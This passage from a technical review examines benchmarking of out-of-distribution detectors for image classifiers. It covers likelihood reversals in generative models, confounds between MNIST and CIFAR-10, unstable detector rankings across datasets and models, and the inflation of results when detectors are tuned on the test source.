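Some OOD detectors use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns a probability density p(x) from the training images, and the detector flags images with low density. Researchers often report the density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

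In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that can compute an image's probability density exactly, on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.39, and a lower figure means a higher density. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of SVHN, even though the model had seen no images like these in training.

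The same reversal occurred with several other pairs of datasets. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, assigned higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to clothing. One trained on the faces in CelebA assigned higher likelihood to house numbers, and one trained on ImageNet did the same for house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the one case tested in the opposite direction, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. The reversal also occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

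*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the paper's correction for image complexity, explained below.

| Abnormal images | Density alone | Density with correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
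| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

In a study with CIFAR-10 as the normal dataset and MNIST as the abnormal one, a density-based detector would rank nearly every pair of normal and abnormal images in the wrong order. If the study used random noise instead of MNIST, the same detector would appear perfect. Reversing the detector's score would correct the MNIST result but make the detector fail on noise.

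### Explanations of the reversal

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the higher density of house-number images to their smaller variance. Suppose a model's density is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that log p(x) is a constant minus x²/2. For data that match the model, log p(x) averages 0.5 below that constant. For data with the same mean but half the standard deviation, it averages only 0.125 below, so the model assigns them a higher density. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but a smaller variance. Reducing the contrast of images raised their density, which supports this explanation.

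*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested the variance account by adding faint noise to the house-number images. The noise pushed their density below that of CIFAR-10, but raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, well under CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (The paper gives the noise's variance as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, less than two grey levels out of 255.) Variance therefore can't be the general explanation, although the 2018 derivation covered only a restricted form of Glow.

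The image background may also affect a detector's result. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Fashion-MNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's density under the model and its share of zero (black) pixels. MNIST digits have more black around them than the clothes in Fashion-MNIST do, so the model gives them a higher density.

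Ren and colleagues then trained a second model on randomly altered images, so that it learned mainly the background, and subtracted its log density from the first model's. The AUROC with MNIST as the abnormal dataset rose from 9% to over 99%. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that an attempt to reproduce this with the published code failed, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

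The reversal on this pair also depends on which formula the model uses for the probability of a pixel. In *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021), the Bernoulli formula, which suits black-and-white pixels, gave AUROCs below 50%, and the Gaussian formula gave AUROCs above 90%.

Serrà and colleagues proposed complexity as a broader explanation. They estimated an image's complexity as its size in bits per dimension after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between density and complexity was stronger than −0.9. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which made the images simpler and changed nothing else, the density rose at each step. Their correction subtracts the compressed size from the model's bits per dimension, so an image no longer looks normal merely because it is simple.

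This account fits the direction of the reversal, since house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also describes the reversal as strongest when the normal images are the more complex ones. By the same reasoning, a density detector should easily flag CIFAR-10 photographs when MNIST is the normal dataset. A study using these two datasets could therefore report near-perfect detection or almost complete failure, depending on which one it treats as normal.

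Lu and colleagues found the preference for simple images in several very different kinds of network. It doesn't seem to come from simple training images, because a Glow model trained on a single complex photograph still ranked new images in almost the same order as the fully trained model. The network DINOv2 showed no clear preference on enlarged CIFAR-10 images but showed one on ImageNet, so a study restricted to CIFAR-10 would have wrongly treated DINOv2 as an exception. Lu and colleagues did not establish what causes the preference.

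The number of values per image may also affect a detector's result. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations away from it. An image near the centre can therefore have a high density and still be unlike the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether an input's density is typical of the training data, rather than whether it is high.

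If high dimension causes reversals, they should be rarer in data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested density detectors on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, and concluded that reversals are rare in such data. They attribute this to the lower dimension and to weaker correlations between columns than between neighbouring pixels.

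However, their definition makes reversals rarer because it requires most other detectors to do better, and each of those to lead by a clear margin. A single detector with a tiny lead is therefore enough to rule out a reversal. Still, density had the highest average AUROC of the 14 detectors they compared, at 86%, which would be unlikely if reversals were frequent.

Researchers still disagree about whether density is a useful score for images. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that the problem is the use of raw pixels, and that density is competitive with the best detectors when computed on features from a pre-trained network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) casts more doubt on density, because in its experiments a better model of the training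 images was not reliably a better detector.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order of likelihoods by adding more noise to images that resemble the training data less. The method works even if the model receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the measure of resemblance.

### Colour and file format

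MNIST can't show whether a detector depends on colour, and recent work on medical images suggests that many do. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis score, a common detector, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Across 40 detectors and seven benchmarks, most did worse when the foreign object differed in colour from the part of the image the classifier had learned to examine. To check that colour was responsible, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured some of the objects without changing their texture.

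Their explanation is that changes of colour tend to fall in directions where the training variance is high, so they add little to the Mahalanobis score. The score measures how far an image's features lie from the training average and divides the squared distance in each direction by the training variance in that direction. A shift of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared score where the variance is 100, and 100 where the variance is 0.01. On MNIST, by contrast, the border pixels provide directions with almost no variance, where even a slight change can raise the score a lot.

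Differences in file format can also reveal an image's class. *Déjà VAE* (2026) examines Chameleon, a benchmark for telling AI-generated images from real ones, and finds that image width alone separates the two groups perfectly. Current detectors that resize every image first barely use this clue, and removing it lowered their performance by at most 4 points. The additional resizing and JPEG compression needed to remove it lowered performance by 5 to 11 points, so preprocessing had a larger effect than the width clue.

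Pairing MNIST with CIFAR-10 creates a similar shortcut. To run an MNIST digit through a CIFAR-10 network, researchers have to enlarge it and copy its grey values into the red, green and blue channels. A program that only checks whether the three channels are identical would separate the two datasets almost perfectly, since few CIFAR-10 photographs are grey.

### What the two datasets can vary

| Feature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
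|---|---|---|
| Constant pixels | Most of the border | None |
| Colour | Grey | Full colour |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 |
| Variety within a class | Ways of writing one digit | Different animals or vehicles, poses and backgrounds |
| Preprocessing | Centred on a black background | Cropped and shrunk to a small square |

The number of classes can affect a detector's result, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten. The kernel-density detector, for example, compares an image with the training images of one class. Each class has about 6,000 training images in MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10, but only about 1,200 in ImageNet.

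The other five features all change at once between the two datasets, so if a detector works on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10, the cause could be any of them, or the different network. The two datasets also cover only a narrow range of these features. A colour image at the usual ImageNet size has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and in the 2018 OD-test benchmark, detection became less accurate as dimension and variety increased.

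Researchers can easily separate some of these features. Converting CIFAR-10 to grey removes the colour but keeps the image size and classes. Adding faint noise to the borders of all MNIST training and test images removes the constant pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of classes as MNIST, but its items fill more of the frame. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images is a poor way to test higher dimensions because it adds pixels without adding detail.

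## Whether the best detector on one dataset is the best on another

A detector can do worse on a new dataset and still be the right choice there, as long as the other detectors score even lower. Someone choosing between detectors therefore needs their ranking to stay the same across datasets, even if their AUROCs change.

### Two toy datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two artificial datasets such that one detector does better on the first and another does better on the second. Each input is a point on a plane, and a linear classifier separates two classes of normal points with a line. One detector flags points near the line, where the classifier's maximum softmax probability is low. The other flags points far from every training point.

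The first dataset has three tight clusters along a diagonal: two normal classes centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and OOD points centred on (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's line runs between the two normal classes, near (−6, −6). The OOD points are about three times as far from this line as the normal points are, so the classifier assigns them to the second class more confidently than it does that class's real members. The softmax detector therefore scores every OOD point as more normal than every normal point, which gives an AUROC of 0%. The distance detector reaches 100% because the OOD points are roughly 12 units from the nearest normal cluster.

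In the second dataset, the OOD points centre on (0, 0), between the two normal classes. The first class has nine points in a ring around (−5, −5) and six more near (−0.8, −0.8), next to the OOD points. The second class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The softmax detector reaches 100% because the OOD points are closer to the classifier's line than any normal point.

The distance detector gets only 32.5% because of the stragglers. Half of the normal points served as training data, so an OOD point usually has a training point about 1.1 units away. A test point on the first ring is at least 1.7 units from any training point, since that is the distance to its neighbour on the ring. The detector therefore gives many normal points higher anomaly scores than the OOD points.

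This second failure depends on how the detector measures distance. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances to all training points in a class, instead of using only the nearest point, the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%. That version would also work on the first dataset, so the toy examples don't rule out a distance detector that does well on both.

A single detector is unlikely to be the best on every possible dataset. Unless detector A ranks every possible OOD image at least as well as detector B does, B ranks some images better, and a dataset made of those images would favour B. The datasets people actually use may or may not differ enough for this to matter.

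### Sixteen dataset pairs

Tajwar and colleagues looked for such reversals among real images. They compared the softmax detector with two popular alternatives, ODIN and Mahalanobis.

ODIN starts from the classifier's raw outputs, or logits, and divides them by a large number called the temperature before applying the softmax function. Ordinary softmax pushes the probability of a confident answer so close to 1 that a logit lead of 15 and a lead of 20 look almost the same. With K classes and a very high temperature T, the largest probability is roughly

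1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K × T),

so the size of the lead still counts. The full method also changes each image slightly to raise its confidence. The best size for this change depends on the OOD images, which the detector isn't supposed to have seen, so Tajwar and colleagues left the step out of their main comparison.

The Mahalanobis detector, which also appeared in the work on ink marks, here measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. It scales that distance using a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of features varies together.

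The study trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and combined these datasets with seven sources of OOD images to form 16 pairs. It then repeated the experiments with a tenth of the training data.

| Comparison | Pairs won, full training data | Pairs won, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
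| ODIN against softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

Even with full training data, swapping the roles of two datasets could change which detector did better. Mahalanobis beat ODIN by 90% to 86% when CIFAR-10 was the normal dataset and CIFAR-100 the abnormal one, but ODIN won by 79% to 75% when the roles were reversed. Researchers who tested only one of these pairings would have recommended a detector that loses on the other.

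Tajwar and colleagues attribute the collapse of Mahalanobis on small training sets to its covariance matrix. ResNet-34 produces 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 images from which to estimate them. Their own detector, POD, averages the squared distances to 20 training images per class and needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis on 4 of the 16 pairs with full data and on 10 with a tenth of it, which supports their explanation. But the classifiers also became much worse with less data. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so poorer features may account for some of the change.

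The choice of OOD images may have favoured Mahalanobis. Six of the 16 pairs use resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues exclude both from OpenOOD v1.5 because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. With full training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on all six. On the other ten pairs, it won six with full data and two with a tenth of the data. Without the resized images, the ranking still reverses when training data is reduced, but Mahalanobis's lead with full data is much smaller.

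Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too broad a problem for any one method to be best, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which the ranking of methods is stable.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

All the images in those 16 pairs were 32 × 32 pixels. OpenOOD v1.5 extends the comparison to larger images and about 40 methods. Two of them show how far the order can move:

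- KNN, for k nearest neighbours, compares an image's features with those of the training images and flags the image if even its closest matches are far away. It is a close relative of the distance detector in the toy example.
- ASH, for activation shaping, removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network, simplifies the rest and computes the suspicion score from the output that results.

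The table gives average AUROCs for near-OOD images, which are the harder ones.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-200 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
| Softmax | 88.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 61.9% | 55.4% |

Post-hoc detection methods work on an already trained classifier. KNN ranked first of 20 such methods on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K. ASH ranked 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K.

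The network changed along with the dataset, from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, so the two outer columns can't show which change caused the reversal. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. With that network, KNN went from leading by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 to trailing by 0.8 on ImageNet-200. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, it trailed by 7.1. About 16 points of the 22-point shift therefore occurred without a change in architecture.

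The whole ranking follows the same pattern. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the 19 post-hoc methods with near-OOD results on all three datasets, it works out as follows:

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 (same architecture) | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K (different architecture) | 0.83 |

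Two ImageNet rankings from different architectures agree more closely than two ResNet-18 rankings from different datasets. However, part of the agreement in the last row arises because the same four methods take the last four places in the same order. A benchmark may therefore identify poor detectors more reliably than it identifies the best one.

The OOD images used with ImageNet-200 differ from those used with CIFAR-10, so the shift in results could come from the normal images, the OOD images or both.

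A method's performance can also depend on the network, even on the same dataset. On ImageNet-1K, ASH was one of the two best post-hoc methods with ResNet-50, but it did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. The advantage of methods that change how the classifier learns also depended on the dataset. RotPred, which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, beat every post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 with 92.7%. On ImageNet-1K it reached 76.5%, behind ASH and several others.

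Studies disagree on how detectors rank even on CIFAR-10 alone. Tajwar and colleagues found that Mahalanobis outperformed softmax by about 3 points against both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used the same two sources of OOD images, but without the resizing artefacts, and found that softmax outperformed Mahalanobis by about 4 points on average. The two studies also used different networks and training schedules.

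### One model, seventeen datasets

In these experiments, each new normal dataset required a newly trained classifier. Vision-language models avoid this complication. They learn from images paired with text and can measure how well any image matches any phrase. To classify a photo of a bird, researchers give the model a list of species names and choose the one that matches the photo best, with no further training. This is called zero-shot classification, and it lets researchers change the dataset while keeping every weight in the network the same.

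De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, used this approach in a preprint from July 2026. They tested seven detectors on 17 normal datasets with the model CLIP, then compared five of the detectors across CLIP and two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. Four of the seven appear below:

- MaxLogit uses the image's similarity to its best-matching class name.
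- MCM applies the softmax function to the similarities and takes the largest result.
- NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words that don't name a class, and treats a good match with those words as suspicious.
- Mahalanobis works as before, on CLIP's features.

The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector missed with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of normal images. Lower is better, and random flagging would miss 95%.

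| Normal dataset | Mahalanobis | NegLabel | MaxLogit | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 70% | 24% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39% | 89% | 65% | 83% |
| ImageNet-1K | 96% | 47% | 75% | 61% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0% | 38% | 61% | 98% |
| Paintings | 90% | 50% | 99% | 90% |

A researcher who tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would probably choose Mahalanobis and reject NegLabel. But on ImageNet-1K, NegLabel was the best of the seven detectors, and Mahalanobis did no better than flagging images at random. Every detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset.

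De la Jara and colleagues grouped the datasets into 13 units for the comparison across models. With CLIP, MaxLogit performed best on seven units, and one of three other detectors performed best on each of the remaining six. The best detector depended on the model for 7 of the 13 units. Few of the results were near-ties. When the researchers resampled the images, the same detector came first more than 95% of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and unit.

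Their explanation distinguishes two properties of an image's similarity scores. The level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is the amount by which it exceeds the average. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names, and another has 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. Their levels differ but their sharpness is the same. MCM gives both images the same score, because adding a constant to every similarity doesn't change the softmax output. MaxLogit gives them different scores, because it uses the level, but it ignores sharpness.

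Which property is useful depends on the dataset. Photographs of birds match the names of bird species better than other images do, so the level of the match separates the two groups well, but MCM discards that information. With the 1,000 class names of ImageNet-1K, many unfamiliar images match some name fairly well, but normal images tend to match one name much better than the rest, which favours MCM. Even normal satellite images don't match one name much better than the rest, so MCM fails on them.

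The number of classes itself affects how detectors compare. De la Jara and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet classes and found that MaxLogit did worse relative to MCM as the number grew. Testing only on MNIST and CIFAR-10 can't reveal this effect because both have ten classes.

A different explanation applies to NegLabel, which chose almost the same extra words for every dataset. Those words describe the kinds of objects found around ImageNet's classes. Compared with MCM, they reduced the share of missed images by 13 percentage points on ImageNet-1K but increased it by 38 points on MNIST.

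The researchers tested their account by building a wrapper that flags an image if the original score, the level or the sharpness looks unusual. Across five tasks, adding level and sharpness to MCM cut the average share of missed images from 43% to 31%. Adding random noise instead raised it to 54%, so the gain didn't come just from having more reasons to flag. But on nine versions of the three models, the wrapper made 55 of 135 results worse. Level and sharpness seem to explain a good part of the reversals on CLIP and less on other models.

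Many of the study's datasets shared one pool of OOD images, and the researchers didn't remove every image that showed a familiar class, so some of the "missed" images may have been normal. This can't explain the contrast between MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, because the researchers used OOD images chosen for each of those datasets.

### Whether average rank settles the choice

A defender of benchmarks could accept all these reversals and still argue that a detector that ranks well on average over many datasets is a sensible default, even if it is not the best on any of them.

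The OpenOOD results give this reply some support. Temperature scaling, which is softmax with a temperature fitted to make the probabilities more accurate, ranked fourth, first and third among post-hoc methods on the three datasets in the table above. It was never more than 2.6 points behind the best post-hoc method. KNN and ASH each ranked first on one dataset, but KNN was 7.1 points behind the best on ImageNet-1K and ASH was 15.4 points behind on CIFAR-10. Someone who knew nothing about the target would do better with temperature scaling than with either of them. The method with the best average can also stay the same across models. MaxLogit had the lowest average share of missed images on CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core.

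Which detector is best across several datasets can still depend on whether one counts wins or averages AUROCs. With a tenth of the training data, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs, yet their mean AUROCs were almost equal, at 77.8% and 77.6%. Mahalanobis often lost by a little but won twice by about 30 points or more, both times with house numbers as the OOD images.

The choice of datasets matters just as much. MaxLogit leads on CLIP when the 13 units count equally. If ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST each count for a third instead, the best detector is GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also examines parts of the image. Neither weighting is wrong, but neither matches the images a particular user will have.

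A detector with a good average can also fail badly on a single dataset. Over 16 of the CLIP datasets, Mahalanobis had the lowest average share of missed images, 35%, but it missed 96% on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel averaged 37%, and its worst result was 89%. A user who must avoid a complete failure might reasonably prefer a detector with a worse average and a better worst case, though all seven detectors have worst cases too poor to rely on.

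Averages over more datasets are more informative. In their 2026 study of tabular data, Kim, Phee and Yoon averaged over 47 datasets, enough for the tests that Demšar recommends. NegLabel ranks second of the seven CLIP detectors when averaged over the 16 datasets, but last when averaged over only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

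## Testing on a kind of OOD input the detector was not tuned on

In a study with one normal and one abnormal dataset, researchers often tune the detector on some of the abnormal images and test it on the rest. This can make the detector look far better than it is, even though the tuning and test images don't overlap, which would be enough for a fair test in most of machine learning.

### Why spare images from the same source are not enough

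A detector that had only memorised its tuning images would fail on spare images from the same source, but one that relies on a feature common to the whole source could still pass, because the spare images have that feature too.

Suppose MNIST digits are the normal images and Fashion-MNIST clothing provides the abnormal images used for tuning. Clothing has large areas of mid-grey, while digits are almost entirely black and white, so tuning might produce a detector that flags any image with many mid-grey pixels. Suppose it accepts 98% of new digits and flags 96% of new clothing, for an accuracy of 97% on equal numbers of each. It is then tested on NotMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces, which are also mostly black and white. If it flags only 4% of the letters, its accuracy on equal numbers of digits and letters is 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. These figures are invented, but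 real detectors fail in the same way.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, trace the problem to the basic machine learning assumption that test data and later inputs come from the same distribution. Test accuracy predicts accuracy on later inputs only if this assumption holds. It is often reasonable for the normal images, but nobody knows the distribution of all the non-digit inputs that people might give a digit classifier. Adding a "none of these" class to the classifier doesn't solve this, because no finite sample covers everything that isn't a digit.

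### OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a benchmark, OD-test, that uses three datasets at a time:

1. Choose a source dataset of normal images, and train the classifier (or whatever other model the detector needs) on its training images.
2. Choose an outlier dataset. Use it, together with the source's validation images, to tune a rule that accepts or rejects each image.
3. Freeze the rule, and measure its accuracy on the source's test images and a different outlier dataset.
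4. Repeat step 3 with every other outlier dataset, then return to step 2 with a new tuning dataset. Average all the accuracies.

With MNIST as the source and only Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST as outliers, OD-test has two rounds. Tuning on Fashion-MNIST and testing on NotMNIST gives the 51% from the example above. Suppose that tuning on NotMNIST and testing on Fashion-MNIST gives 89%. The OD-test score then averages to 70%, whereas a study that tuned and tested on Fashion-MNIST would have reported 97%.

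The score is an accuracy, not an AUROC, so a badly placed threshold lowers it. Testing on the additional dataset also takes little extra work, because the classifier and the normal images stay the same.

Shafaei, Little and Schmidt, in *OD test*, the accompanying code repository, list six datasets that can act as the source and nine that can supply outliers, two of which are random noise. The images range from MNIST's 784 values to the 27,648 of STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Shafaei and colleagues ran each detector on all 308 compatible triplets, and many of them also on all 46 compatible pairs, where the same outlier dataset served for tuning and testing. These totals fit a design in which four sources have eight outlier datasets each and two have seven:

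There are 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 pairs and 4 × (8 × 7) + 2 × (7 × 6) = 308 triplets.

The missing combination is probably CIFAR-10 with STL-10, since nine of their ten classes are the same.

### What the third dataset changed

The simplest detector in the study was a binary classifier trained directly to tell the source images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers lost the most accuracy.

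Detectors with little to tune also had trouble with larger images. ODIN did best on them, but its average accuracy was below 80%. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal images, so it should reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. It detected OOD inputs almost perfectly on MNIST but did much worse on more complex datasets. A generative model that flagged images to which it assigned low density did worse than guessing in some settings, as expected from the reversals that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

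Difficulty depended on more than image size. With its hundred classes, CIFAR-100 was much harder for most detectors than CIFAR-10, and about as hard as the datasets with larger images. A detector that compared pixels with those of the nearest training images did better on STL-10 than on Tiny ImageNet, although STL-10's images are larger. Shafaei and colleagues suggest that Tiny ImageNet is harder because its images are more varied.

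Some of these results are now out of date. In 2018, detectors that compared raw pixels performed close to chance on large images, but comparing a network's features works much better. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, the feature-based KNN detector reached an AUROC of 90% when separating ImageNet-1K images from far-OOD images.

The third dataset can also change which detector looks best. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) presents a detector with no settings to tune on OOD images. According to the paper, the detector outperformed existing methods on OD-test but was "at least comparable" to them when those methods could tune on explicit OOD samples, so a conventional comparison would have hidden much of its advantage.

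### How much of a reported gain survives

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured the same effect on more recent networks. They used 11 public ImageNet-1K networks and trained six architectures three times each on CIFAR-100. They varied how much of the detector they fitted on OOD images, rather than comparing finished detectors.

Lee and Kang split every OOD dataset in half and fitted each detector in two ways. To test a detector on photographs of textures, for example, they fitted it under the usual protocol on one half of the texture images. Under the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on halves of all the other OOD datasets and used no texture images. They tested both versions on the other half of the texture images, so the difference between the two AUROCs comes only from which OOD datasets supplied the fitting images. They call this difference the inflation.

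| What they fitted on OOD images | ImageNet-1K, usual | ImageNet-1K, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, chosen on the benchmark's validation set | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| One constant, chosen on the dataset under test | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
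| A weight for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

Fitting a weight for every feature appears to gain 9.8 points over fitting nothing on ImageNet-1K, but the gain is only 2.5 points when the test dataset was not used for tuning. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. Someone who used the usual protocol on CIFAR-100 would choose the detector that does worst on data from an unfamiliar source.

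The gap is even larger at a fixed threshold where the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal images. On ImageNet-1K, the same detector misses 5% of OOD images from the kind of source it was tuned on and 35% of those from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the share it misses rises from 26% to 80%.

Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate results on average on either ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-100. Many detector papers tune this way, so the study doesn't discredit all tuning on OOD images. But that constant hardly improved on having none, adding 0.3 points on ImageNet-1K and losing 0.1 on CIFAR-100, so there was little gain to inflate. The designated validation set is also one of the test sets in both benchmarks, which makes the check slightly less independent than it sounds.

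### What a detector learns about a source

Lee and Kang tested whether the inflation comes from overfitting by detectors with too many parameters. They gave neural networks of different sizes the same 13 summary measures, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest outputs. Increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 raised the inflation on ImageNet-1K only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out AUROC hardly changed.

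The detector's ability to identify which class an image was close to mattered more. For example, if house numbers usually land near a CIFAR-100 classifier's "clock" class and textures usually land near "leopard", a detector fitted on house numbers can learn to flag whatever lies fairly near "clock". That rule works on new house numbers but not on textures.

Lee and Kang removed this clue by sorting each image's distances to every class from smallest to largest. The sorted list has the same numbers but no longer shows which distance belongs to which class. They then fitted the same linear detector on each version. With unsorted distances, the inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet-1K and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. Sorting reduced it to 3.1 and 6.8, and the inflation fell on all 17 networks.

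The choice of protocol could reverse a comparison between two detectors. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the unsorted version beat the sorted one by 4.6 points under the usual protocol but lost to it by 13.5 points under the hold-out protocol.

For linear detectors, geometry explains the inflation. Let Δ be the arrow from the average normal image to the average image of the OOD dataset under test, in the space of whatever measurements the detector uses, scaled by how much those measurements vary. A detector fitted on that dataset scores images along Δ and separates the two groups by the arrow's full length, ‖Δ‖. A detector fitted on other datasets scores images along their average arrow instead. If the two arrows are at an angle θ, the separation is only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

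‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

For the 13 summary measures on ImageNet-1K, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine was 0.891. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.18 from these values, and the measured loss was 0.17. For 13 random combinations of the features, which can reveal class identity, the length was 0.55 and the cosine was 0.403. Here the formula predicts a loss of about 0.33, and the measured loss was 0.41. Over 274 combinations of network and detector input, predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

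A researcher can use this formula to predict inflation without running the hold-out protocol, but needs at least two OOD datasets, because the formula uses the angle between two arrows and each dataset gives only one.

### A score with nothing to fit

Lee and Kang needed a reference score that nobody had tuned on OOD images, so they constructed one, VarRatio. It uses the squared distances d₁, …, d_C from an image's features to the average features of each of the C classes:

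S(x) = log(smallest distance) − log(variance of the distances).

An image with distances 2, 10 and 12 is close to one class and far from the rest. The variance is about 18.7, so S = log(2/18.7) ≈ −2.2. An image with distances 7, 8 and 9 isn't close to any class in particular, and its score is log(7/0.67) ≈ 2.3, which is much more suspicious.

VarRatio had the highest average AUROC of the 11 detectors compared on each benchmark, even though four of the others had a constant chosen using the test images. On ImageNet-1K, a linear detector fitted to the two quantities VarRatio uses on four OOD datasets and tested on the fifth scored only 0.2 points higher than VarRatio.

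It did worse than its average suggests on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where it ranked ninth of the 11, with 76.5% against 78.1% for maximum softmax probability. It also missed 73% of all OOD images on CIFAR-100 when wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. A detector with nothing to tune is protected from inflated results, but it can still be unreliable.

### Whether more tuning sources help

Shafaei and colleagues recommend that anyone who fits a detector on OOD images use as varied a set of outliers as possible. Lee and Kang's results support this. When they fitted the unsorted distances on one OOD dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC was 84.8% on ImageNet-1K and 67.0% on CIFAR-100. Fitting on four datasets raised the ImageNet-1K average to 90.1%, and fitting on five raised the CIFAR-100 average to 76.1%. Both averages were still rising when the benchmarks had no more datasets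 to add.

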